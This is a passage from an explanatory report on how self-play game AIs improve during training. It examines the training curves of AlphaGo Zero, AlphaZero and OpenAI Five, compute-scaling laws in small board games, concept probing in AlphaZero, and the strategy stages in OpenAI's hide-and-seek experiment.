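| Version | Games against top players | Net loss in points | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

These published systems differed in more than the amount of training. Version 1.0 added hand-designed inputs to the network, and version 2.0 added a short search as well as much more training. The samples are also so small that, even if every game had been worth a single point, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the first and last averages by about 0.2 points, which is nearly the whole difference. Players can also double the stakes, so chance has a larger effect than this.

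Kit Woolsey, one of the top players of the time, provided better evidence of TD-Gammon's final level. He analysed dozens of its games, using a computer to play out the difficult positions thousands of times, and concluded that the program's positional judgement was far better than his own. But a version with 80 internal units stopped improving after about 1.5 million games.

### AlphaGo Zero: three days and forty days

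Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero in two separate runs and plotted the Elo ratings of successive versions against training time. The shorter run lasted three days, with 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps. The longer run lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games and 3.1 million training steps, and its network had twice as many layers.

The program overtook AlphaGo Lee 36 hours into the three-day run, at a rating of about 3,739. The text gives no rating for the end of this run, but other results show that progress had slowed. A chart in DeepMind (2017), the announcement of the program, puts the older Go program Crazy Stone at about 1,900. The program started from random play, which must be far below that, so it gained well over 1,800 points in the first 36 hours. It can hardly have gained more than 1,446 in the second 36 hours, because that would have taken it to 5,185,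 the final rating of the larger network after 40 days.

The 40-day run slowed down much more than the shorter one. If the larger network also needed about two days to pass AlphaGo Lee, it gained 1,446 Elo points over the other 38 days, an average of 38 points a day. In the first half of the shorter run, the program gained more than that every hour.

Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Their setup probably helped, because each training step drew positions from the latest 500,000 games, a tenth of all the games in the three-day run, so a newly discovered tactic entered the training data gradually. They would also have missed small jumps, because they tested each new checkpoint over 400 games, and a result of that size has a standard error of about 17 Elo points for two evenly matched players.

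When a training curve bends, the first thing to check is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the network's parameters. Cutting it often brings a quick gain as the parameters settle, followed by slower learning. Silver and colleagues cut it by a factor of ten after 400,000 steps and again after 600,000. If the steps were evenly spaced, the cuts came about 41 and 62 hours into the three-day run, so the program overtook AlphaGo Lee before the first one. In the 40-day run, both cuts came within the first fifth of training. Slow progress over the last 2.5 million steps therefore wasn't caused by a later cut, although the low rate may have contributed.

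### AlphaZero: how long the last few hundred points took

AlphaZero's record is more useful because Silver and colleagues report both when it passed a strong program in each game and how it scored in a match after training. The Elo formula converts those match scores into rating leads. All three training runs lasted 700,000 steps.

| Game | Program overtaken | Steps needed | Share of steps still to come | Result after training | Rating lead |
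|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 | 57% | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 | 84% | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 76% | 60 wins, 40 losses against three-day AlphaGo Zero | 70 |

In chess, AlphaZero's last 100 Elo points or so took more than half the run. In shogi, it took 110,000 steps to get from random moves to the level of the world-champion program, and another 590,000 to gain about 400 more points. The Go result isn't directly comparable, because the opponent in the final match was three-day AlphaGo Zero, which was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee. It had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, which a player 600 points ahead would do less than 5% of the time. AlphaZero therefore probably gained more than 600 points in the last three quarters of its Go run, after reaching AlphaGo Lee's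 level.

The leads in chess and shogi may overstate the value of the later training. The ratings on the curve come from games with one second per move, but in the final matches the programs had a minute per move. AlphaZero benefits more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo does, so part of its lead may come from the extra time.

Frequent draws between strong chess players also compress the Elo scale, as Silver and colleagues point out. A player who never loses but draws 72 games out of 100 is rated only 100 points above the opponent. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many chess experts believe, even a perfect player might not be rated far above Stockfish. The small late gain in chess is therefore partly due to the game and the scale, and it doesn't show that AlphaZero learned more slowly there than in shogi.

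AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in far fewer hours than AlphaGo Zero did, but it generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The two had trained on similar numbers of positions by the time they passed AlphaGo Lee, about 717 million for AlphaGo Zero, if its steps were evenly spaced, and about 676 million for AlphaZero. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the AlphaZero run in the journal version of the paper needed only about 303 million.

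Bends in AlphaZero's training curves are harder to explain than those in AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero's learning rate started at 0.2 and was cut by a factor of ten three times, but the 2017 preprint does not give the steps at which the cuts occurred, so readers can't tell from the preprint alone whether a particular bend followed a cut.

### OpenAI Five: a run that changed as it went

OpenAI Five has the longest and least tidy of these records. Berner and colleagues describe it as a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but only 180 of those 296 days count as training because the team had to restart or return to an earlier version several times. The horizontal axis of their curve shows compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it beat the world champions on 13 April, and 820 ± 50 when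 the team switched it off nine days later. These figures cover only the machines that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Playing the games accounted for about another 60%.

The run fits the usual description at first, rising quickly to a TrueSkill rating of 200. The last 54 points then took most of the compute. By the rough conversion used earlier, those points equal about 1,570 Elo points, more than AlphaGo Zero gained in the rest of its 40-day run after passing AlphaGo Lee.

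The setup changed repeatedly over the ten months because Dota 2's publisher kept releasing new versions of the game and the researchers kept expanding what the program could observe and do. Restarting training after each change would have cost too much, so the team developed methods called "surgery" to carry a trained network over into the new setup.

Adding units to a layer shows how this works. Suppose one layer computes y = W1x + B1 and the next computes z = W2y + B2. The researchers gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero:

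new W1 = [W1; random], new B1 = [B1; random], new W2 = [W2, 0]

The new units become active, but the next layer multiplies their output by zero, so z stays exactly the same. Training can then change those zero weights to useful values. If the outgoing weights had been random too, they would have fed noise into the rest of the network and triggered large updates that destroyed what it had learned.

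A change of this kind should leave skill the same at first and affect only how fast it grows afterwards, so it would appear in the curve as a change of slope. But a change to the game itself can raise or lower the program's skill immediately, and surgery can then preserve its behaviour only approximately.

Berner and colleagues published a dated list of the successful surgeries and major changes. These are some of the larger ones, with iterations of 32 training steps each:

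| Date | Iteration | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | 81,821 | Game version 7.19, with new items and abilities |
| 26 August 2018 | 91,471 | Main part of the network doubled in width; parameters rise from 44 to 157 million |
| 27 September 2018 | 123,821 | Support for more heroes |
| 14 December 2018 | 196,800 | New actions, including buyback, and new information about the game |
| 20 December 2018 | 203,241 | Game version 7.20, with new items and a changed map |
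| 23 January 2019 | 211,191 | Better information about areas and durations of effects |
| 5 April 2019 | 220,076 | Game version 7.21 |

Plotting progress by date would give a very different curve from plotting it by iteration. The run completed almost 82,000 iterations in its first 48 days, but fewer than 9,000 in the 72 days between the last two rows. A plot by iteration would squeeze those 72 days into 4% of its width. Compute is a better axis because the work per iteration grew with the size of the network and the amount of data per step.

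### The bend near 600 petaflop/s-days

The clearest irregularity in OpenAI Five's curve is the late bend mentioned earlier, at around 600 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues connect it with two changes from December 2018: the addition of buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately, and the move to game version 7.20. They attribute the bend partly to measurement, because the rating games were unfair to agents trained before these changes.

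That explanation is plausible, but we don't know how much of the bend it accounts for. The two changes came only six days apart, and the December update also let heroes use items on their allies and gave the program more information about the game. Some of these additions may have made the program stronger as well as better prepared for the test. Rating the older versions on the game they had trained on would show how much of the bend is due to measurement. Separating the effects of the changes would require repeating the run with each change left out in turn, which would have been very expensive at this scale.

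The list of surgeries doesn't contain every possible cause either. It leaves out small changes to the rewards and to the hand-written rules that controlled some of the program's actions. It also leaves out changes to training settings such as the learning rate and the time horizon, which measures how far ahead rewards count:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each decision of delay. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When the researchers trained an already trained agent further with longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes, it won more often against its earlier self. Raising the horizon during a run could therefore speed up progress again after a slow stretch, without changing the game or the network.

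Settings for handling data can have an even larger effect. In experiments on the first week or so of training, run at an eighth of the later scale, using the same data two or three times halved the speed of learning. Using it eight times sometimes prevented the program from becoming competent at all. Data that was only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning significantly. Making each training batch eight times larger brought the program to a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. A slow stretch or a plateau can therefore come from the engineering, even when the program could still learn much more from the game.

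### What Rerun revealed about the slow end

After the match against the world champions, the team trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch. Training began in May 2019 and used the final game version, network design and training settings throughout. It took about two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than a fifth of OpenAI Five's total. The finished Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which is a lead of at least 676 points by the Elo formula.

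Rerun had the same design as OpenAI Five but became far stronger on much less compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped. The end of OpenAI Five's curve is therefore not good evidence that its network or self-play was near its limit. Berner and colleagues conclude that the original had levelled off at a lower skill than training from scratch could reach. Its history of surgeries and changing game versions was probably the cause, though they did not establish which part of that history was responsible.

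Rerun doesn't show that the surgeries were a mistake. Its settings and environment came from ten months of trial and error on the first program, so the team could not have started with a run like this. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Comparing total compute is also slightly unfair, since OpenAI Five's total includes the compute used to find out what worked, but this doesn't affect the comparison of final strength.

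OpenAI Five and Rerun were each trained only once, so nobody knows how much another random seed would have changed either curve. Matches against humans confirm how strong the finished program was, but not how its strength grew during training. In April 2019 the public played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five and lost 99.4% of them, although humans abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost.

### AlphaStar and the public projects

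AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained at about the same time and reached professional level. Its progress is harder to compare with the other runs because it was a league of agents rather than a single program playing copies of itself. Berner and colleagues explain that some of these agents had the task of beating particular groups of the others. A rating within such a league depends on which opponents it contains at the time. AlphaStar's training also used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as what order to construct buildings in, which is help that AlphaZero did not have. Its rise therefore isn't evidence of how fast self-play from random moves would have progressed in StarCraft II.

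Public projects help check results from companies that rarely repeat their largest training runs. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero's method for Go that won all 20 games against top professionals. This confirms that another team could reach superhuman strength with the method, but the games measured the program's strength only at the end of training.

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, its closest counterpart in chess, have longer public histories, with published ratings for successive networks. Both projects have moved to larger networks over the years, so their histories resemble OpenAI Five's more than AlphaZero's. A jump in the ratings may therefore reflect a switch to a larger network, and only the project's change log can show whether it does. The ratings also come largely from matches between each project's own networks, so a long rise can include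 some of the inflation that affects any self-play ladder.

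## Does playing strength rise predictably with compute?

DeepMind and OpenAI did their best-known training runs only once or a few times each, which is too few to measure how much skill extra compute reliably adds. Measuring that requires many low-compute runs of different sizes, in games small enough to check against perfect play. Jones did this for Hex, and Neumann and Gros did it for Connect Four and Pentago. In all three games, the best rating achieved at each amount of compute rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until the players get close to perfect play.

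### Jones's Hex players

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. He used every size from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest board on which the program MoHex can play perfectly. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models, ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Training them all took only about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

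Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and had each pair play 1,024 matches, half with each colour. The results gave the differences between the checkpoints' ratings. Matches between the best players and MoHex were then used to set the scale so that perfect play had a rating of zero.

Jones fitted a model with five parameters to the compute frontier, the best rating across all runs. If b is the width of the board and C is the compute in arithmetic operations, his fitted values give:

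floor = 570 − 270b

incline = 510 log10(C) − 430b − 4,400

rating = the incline, but never below the floor or above 0

The floor is the level of random play. The model has two change points, one where the incline leaves the floor and one where it reaches perfect play. Putting board sizes into the formulas gives these approximate values:

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which improvement starts | Compute needed for perfect play |
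|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

Along the incline, playing strength rises by 510 Elo points (Jones rounds this to 500) for every tenfold increase in compute. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, or 10^(430/510).

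Jones also writes that the compute needed for the first improvement over random play grows fourfold with each step, and that the distance from random to perfect play grows by 500 points. His fitted values instead imply a factor of about two and an increase of 270 points. The smaller numbers are probably right, because Jones puts the whole distance on the 9×9 board at about 2,000 points, and six steps of 500 would add up to 3,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect the slope or the factor of seven.

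Jones chose the change-point model because its parameters are easier to interpret. He also tried a straight line, which fitted badly at both ends, and a sigmoid, which fitted as well as the change-point model. The model's sharp corners are therefore not evidence that learning starts and stops suddenly.

Intransitivity could have distorted the ratings, so Jones also rated every player by 64,000 games against a single top player. The frontiers were noisier but had the same shape, so the straight line doesn't depend on how Jones calculated the ratings. Its slope did change, from 510 to 600 points, and the factor for perfect play rose from about seven to almost ten.

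In his most impressive test, Jones fitted the model to smaller boards only and used it to predict the frontiers on larger ones. The error was small even at first and shrank as he added more boards to the fit. Researchers could therefore estimate the compute needed for perfect play on a 9×9 board from experiments that use a tiny fraction of it. However, this test extends the pattern to harder versions of the game, and Jones did not test whether the model could predict the result of more compute on the same board.

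Jones looked for spikes as compute increased and as the board grew, and found none. But he warned that this could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on two very different games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and choose from at most seven moves each turn. In Pentago, players try to line up five tokens and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board, which allows up to 288 moves. The researchers trained AlphaZero agents with networks between 4 and 256 neurons wide, using six seeds per setting, and calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

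Ratings in both games rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which means that playing strength follows a power law. To see why, suppose that a player's rating is

r = c log10(X) + d

where X is the training compute and c and d are constants. The rating is also 400 times the logarithm of strength, so dividing by 400 gives

log10(strength) = (c/400) log10(X) + d/400

strength = k × X^α, with α = c/400 and k = 10^(d/400)

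The constant k cancels when two players meet, because only the ratio of their strengths matters. The expected score of player i against player j is then

E = 1 / (1 + (Xj/Xi)^α)

A player with 2 units of compute therefore has the same expected score against a player with 1 unit as a player with 2 million units has against a player with 1 million. The same derivation works if X is the number of parameters in the network.

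On the frontier, the exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games, which is a gain of 220 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros also compared networks of different sizes after training each for 10,000 steps, enough that compute did not limit their strength. In this comparison, strength rose with the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

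These exponents predict the best network size for a given compute budget. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large. The sizes of the players on the frontier matched this prediction well.

The exponent hardly changed when Neumann and Gros averaged the six seeds for each size before drawing the frontier. This suggests that the exponent doesn't depend on lucky seeds, which could have affected the frontier because it keeps only the best player at each level of compute.

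They also checked whether the results came from rating similar players against one another. They took a program that plays Connect Four perfectly and added different amounts of randomness to its moves, which produced opponents ranging from random to perfect play. Ratings based only on games involving these opponents gave almost the same size exponent. This check provides much stronger evidence than a rating ladder made from a system's own checkpoints.

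The close match between the exponents led Neumann and Gros to suggest that whole classes of games might share the same values. Their earlier experiments, in *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, are a reason for caution because the exponents differed between games. They trained four players for each network size, mostly for 2,000 steps, and again found straight lines, but the size exponents were 0.35 for Connect Four, 0.65 for Pentago and 0.45 for Oware, a game in which players capture seeds. Adding a third hidden layer and doubling the training raised the Connect Four exponent to 0.43.

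The difference between the two papers probably comes largely from the length of training, because the later paper shows the exponent rising as training continues. The researchers also changed how long the Connect Four players kept choosing moves with some randomness, which they found can drastically affect learning. The power law has therefore proved more robust than the value of its exponent. Neumann and Gros consider the existence of a power law more important than the exponents' values.

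### How much a doubling of compute is worth

Converting the exponents to expected scores makes them easier to compare. The table includes Oware, for which Neumann and Gros measured a compute exponent of 0.37, and a toy model discussed below.

| Game | Compute exponent | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Expected score with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
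| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 95% |

Jones rounds the 70% for Hex to two thirds, which is the result of a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times out of three. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives the general rule that independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

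Jones speculated that training might work in a similar way, by giving each player a pool of strategies proportional to its compute. He said the match with Hex should be considered a coincidence until someone tested other games. Connect Four and Pentago later turned out to have about half the slope of the toy model, which doesn't support his idea. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so much steeper. They suggest that the type of game may matter, or the network design, since Jones varied both depth and width while they kept depth constant.

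In these experiments, players trained with more compute also use more compute per move. Jones let every player search 64 positions per move, and Neumann and Gros gave theirs 300 simulations, whatever the size of the network. A larger network needs more compute for each simulation, so part of its advantage comes from using more compute during the game. When Neumann and Gros gave their Connect Four players equal compute per move, strength rose more slowly with size, and the trend did not hold for the largest networks.

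On the 9×9 board, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

### A smooth frontier can hide uneven runs

The frontier is made up of points from many different runs, so it can be smooth even if none of the runs are. In a hypothetical set of forty networks, numbered from smallest to largest, network k plays at random, with a rating of 0, until it has used 10^(k/10) units of compute. It then jumps to a rating of 50k and stays there. The frontier rises in steps of only 50 points, so with ordinary measurement error it would look like a straight line with a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, even though the largest network gains 2,000 points all at once.

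Unlike this example, Jones's runs followed rough sigmoids, but the example shows that a smooth frontier alone can't rule out jumps in single runs. Averaging over seeds can also hide jumps. If six runs each jump by 600 points at different times, their average climbs in six steps of 100. A frontier also hides any loss of skill, because it always keeps the best result so far.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a reversal of this kind outside self-play. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), they trained single agents in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. They think this happened because the agents had stopped fighting enemies as they switched to finding the entrance to a dungeon. Their fitted line for ratings does not show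 the reversal because it starts at 10^15 operations, when the reversal had ended.

Single runs also slow down in a way that the frontier does not. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, a network kept improving long after it had reached the frontier, but a larger network soon played better with the same compute. Slow improvement late in a run may therefore mean that the network is too small for the amount of compute used, even if there is still plenty to learn about the game.

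### Why the lines stop at perfect play

In the small games, the rules limit how strong a player can become. A player who meets a perfect opponent in two games of Hex, swapping colours in between, can average at most 50%, however much compute it uses. If the 9×9 line continued past zero, the rating of perfect play, a player with ten times the compute needed for perfect play would have a rating of 510. It would then score 95% against a perfect player, which is impossible.

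The ceiling also limits how much of the line researchers can observe. Jones's fitted incline covers only a threefold increase in compute on the 3×3 board, but more than a 4,000-fold increase on the 9×9 board. Most of the evidence for a straight line therefore comes from the larger boards.

Matches against perfect players confirmed the ceiling in Hex and Connect Four. For Pentago, Neumann and Gros built a nearly perfect benchmark by giving their best trained player ten times as much search and using a four-terabyte database to make all its early moves optimal. They left the networks on the plateau out of their fits of strength against network size. Leaving them out is reasonable when a solver can locate the ceiling, but without one it would be hard to know which results to exclude.

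A rating can stop rising for other reasons. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that networks above a certain size became weaker in Oware and Checkers, probably because they concentrated on unimportant late positions. The ceiling doesn't explain the decline in Oware, because players trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros also write that there is still no complete theory of why reinforcement learning follows scaling laws, so nobody can calculate in advance when a trend will stop holding.

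### Games without a solver

Nobody has solved full-size chess or Go. Both games are finite, so perfect play exists, but we don't know how far the best current players are from it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a game without draws, a player's strength could in principle rise without limit against a fixed opponent, although its win rate can never exceed 100%. Chess is different because many games end in draws.

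Neumann and Gros found that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than the best size under their rule. If the rule also holds for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. The long, slow tails of DeepMind's training curves fit this explanation. But Neumann and Gros did not test it, and they acknowledge that the rule could be different for larger games and another type of network. The lower exponents from Oware also suggest that DeepMind's networks were too small, though by much less. DeepMind may also have had a good reason to keep them small, since a program with a smaller network can search more positions in the same thinking time.

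It is hard to get a precise curve without a solver, as a recent chess project shows. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from random parameters for 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. He rated it against the chess program Stockfish at several fixed levels of search, using published ratings for those levels. With 100,000 simulations per move, the program reached a rating of 3,251.

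Braun measures the effect of compute during play by rating the finished program with different amounts of search. Going from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the last added 137. The gains clearly shrank, but not necessarily because the program was close to perfect play. Braun ran more of the search in parallel at the two highest settings, which makes it less efficient, and draws became much more common as both sides got stronger.

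The ratings also depended on the opponent. With 100 simulations per move, the program was rated 2,328 against one level of Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger one, a larger difference than the stated margins of error can explain. A bend of about a hundred points in a chess rating curve could therefore come from a change of opponents. Braun's result also comes from a single run, during which he enlarged the network, so it doesn't show the highest rating achievable with each amount of compute.

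Self-play can also improve predictably on measures other than playing strength. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started with two untrained networks, one that writes small computer programs and one that learns to predict their output. They then tested the second network on text, images and music, none of which it had trained on. Its best prediction error at each amount of compute followed the formula

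L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is a lower limit on the error, and A and α are positive constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the error and E by the same factor, so each gain is smaller than the last. This curve can't be converted into Elo points, since the network has no opponents. Prediction error can also be a poor guide to skill in games. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that measuring how closely a network's predictions matched a perfect solver was little help in predicting how playing strength grew with size.

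### Do the lines predict the next tenfold increase?

The best test of a scaling law is whether it predicts results at a level of compute that nobody has tried. Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including those by Jones and by Neumann and Gros, for not testing their predictions. This is slightly unfair to Jones, who did predict results for larger boards, but none of these studies held back their largest runs on a fixed game to check whether a law fitted to the smaller runs predicted them.

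Zheng and colleagues measured how ratings rose with compute in Craftax and the shooting game Starpilot. Their agents had no opponents, so the researchers had pairs of agents play the same 1,024 levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings between 10^15 and 10^17 operations. Ratings rose by 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the 220 that Neumann and Gros found in their board games. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the matches were so different.

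With ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the predictions were off by about 41 points in Starpilot and 45 in Craftax, in opposite directions. With a hundred times the compute, they were about 80 points too high in both games. An error of 80 points is the difference between an expected score of 50% and 61%, so the forecasts were still useful. Average game score, the more common measure, was much harder to extrapolate.

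The last tenfold increase in compute added fewer points than the lines predicted. For networks of the size given by the scaling law, the gain was about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with predictions of 241 and 224. The Craftax line may be starting to bend, but a single result isn't enough to distinguish a bend from an ordinary forecasting error. The researchers also tried only one network size per game at the highest level of compute, so another size might have done better.

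## Can single skills appear suddenly while overall strength rises smoothly?

A rating combines the effects of many separate skills, so it can rise smoothly even if a player acquires each skill suddenly. Ratings alone can't show whether this happens, so researchers have looked inside networks for particular concepts, recorded when new behaviour appears, and calculated the combined effect of many small gains.

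### Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to start because players have names for many of its skills, and chess programs contain formulas for some of them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They tested the checkpoints for many human concepts, defined as rules that assign a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the rules came from the chess program Stockfish, which scores features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116.

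AlphaZero's network processes a position in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of 16,384 numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict the concept from one of these lists:

predicted concept = w1 × z1 + w2 × z2 + ... + b

The z's are the layer's numbers. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on up to 100,000 positions from human games, using a method that sets most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe too simple to work out much chess by itself. For concepts with a range of values, they measured its accuracy on 30,000 new positions as

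r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

An r² of 0 means the probe is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is always right. The positions and the fitting method were the same for every checkpoint, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw board position. If a probe did better on a layer's numbers than on the raw board, the network had made the concept easier to read.

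The probe for Stockfish's total score was very inaccurate early in training. Its accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 in the middle of the network by 64,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps.

Probes show what information the network contains, but not how that information relates to its judgement of a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict v, AlphaZero's estimate of the result, from a handful of concepts. The weight of each concept in this prediction shows how closely it goes along with the network's evaluation. Together with the network's choice of opening moves, these weights give a rough timetable:

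| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Material became a strong predictor of the network's evaluation |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network adopted standard openings |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gained weight in the evaluation |
| By about 128,000 | The values of the pieces settled close to those that beginners learn from chess books |

The boundaries are approximate. McGrath and colleagues themselves also describe mobility as gaining influence during the same period as material.

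### How sudden was AlphaZero's learning?

The clearest rapid change was in the openings. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly the same probability. It then adopted 1. e4, one of the two most popular first moves in human chess, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80% by 60,000 steps. After 1. e4 e5, the probability of 2. d4 also rose quickly, but the network dropped it almost as fast in favour of a knight move.

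The rise was fast compared with the whole run, but it took 10,000 steps, which span about ten checkpoints. If it began at 25,000 steps, those 10,000 steps added 40% to the training the program had already received. The rise would look much less abrupt on a logarithmic axis, which researchers use for most scaling curves. A change in the learning rate can't explain it, since the first cut came after 100,000 steps.

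McGrath and colleagues suggest that a player has to learn what the pieces are worth before it can learn good openings. A good opening leads to small advantages later in the game, and these help only a player that can tell a good exchange of pieces from a bad one. This is plausible, and it would explain why a skill can be absent for a long time and then develop quickly. But the order in which the skills appear doesn't prove it, because one skill can appear after another without depending on it.

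Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games played between checkpoints before he saw any of these measurements, and his assessment broadly fits the timetable. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions and the version at 32,000 steps exploited this. He saw king safety as the main improvement by 64,000 steps, and thought that by 128,000 steps the program was much better at judging which attacks would work.

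Overall strength was rising quickly at the same time. McGrath and colleagues played the checkpoints against each other from ten tactical and ten quieter openings, with 100 games from each. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quieter ones. The next doubling, to 128,000 steps, added only 152 and 123. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the rating curve steepened when AlphaZero learned the openings. Its chess run is therefore good evidence that a system can gain knowledge in bursts, but weaker evidence that overall strength rose smoothly while this happened.

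The timing was more repeatable than the choice of moves. Probes on a second training run gave very similar results, and all three runs in the study of first moves started from nearly equal probabilities and narrowed them down. But four runs with different seeds did not all settle on the same reply for Black to the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening. Two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave almost as much to a different reply. The two moves are similar in quality, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The timing also depends on the training settings. The program that generated the games received a new copy of the network every 1,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues note that a different interval would have shifted the start of the rapid change.

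A successful probe may be reading something that merely tends to occur with the concept, and it can't prove that the network uses the information to choose a move. There is also no set r² at which a concept counts as present. A low value may mean that the information is missing, or only that a simple formula can't extract it. A sudden rise in accuracy could therefore mean that existing information became easier to read. The evidence from the openings doesn't have this problem, because it comes directly from the network's move probabilities.

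### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is a more dramatic example, in which one side's solution became the other side's next problem. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so.

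| Approximate games played | New strategy | Problem for the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Hiders in the open are easy to see |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Seekers can't see inside |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | Shelters are no longer safe |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area | Seekers can't bring a ramp to the shelter |
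| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter | Locking the ramps is not enough |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Seekers have no box to ride |

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could hold it and move it along.

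The time between new strategies varied widely. The hiders took about 10 million games to learn to lock the ramps, and the seekers took another 270 million to respond by surfing. One likely reason is that the hiders already knew how to move and lock objects, whereas surfing required an unusual sequence of actions that was rewarded only at the end.

Baker and colleagues plotted three runs with different seeds, along with their average. In their results, the sequence depended on the setup. Runs with training batches a quarter of the default size or smaller never reached the stage of locking the ramps. With less variation in the starting positions and surroundings, fewer strategies appeared, and some were simpler. The times are also rough, since the researchers separately report that their default setup needed 132 million games, rather than 110 million, to reach the locked ramps.

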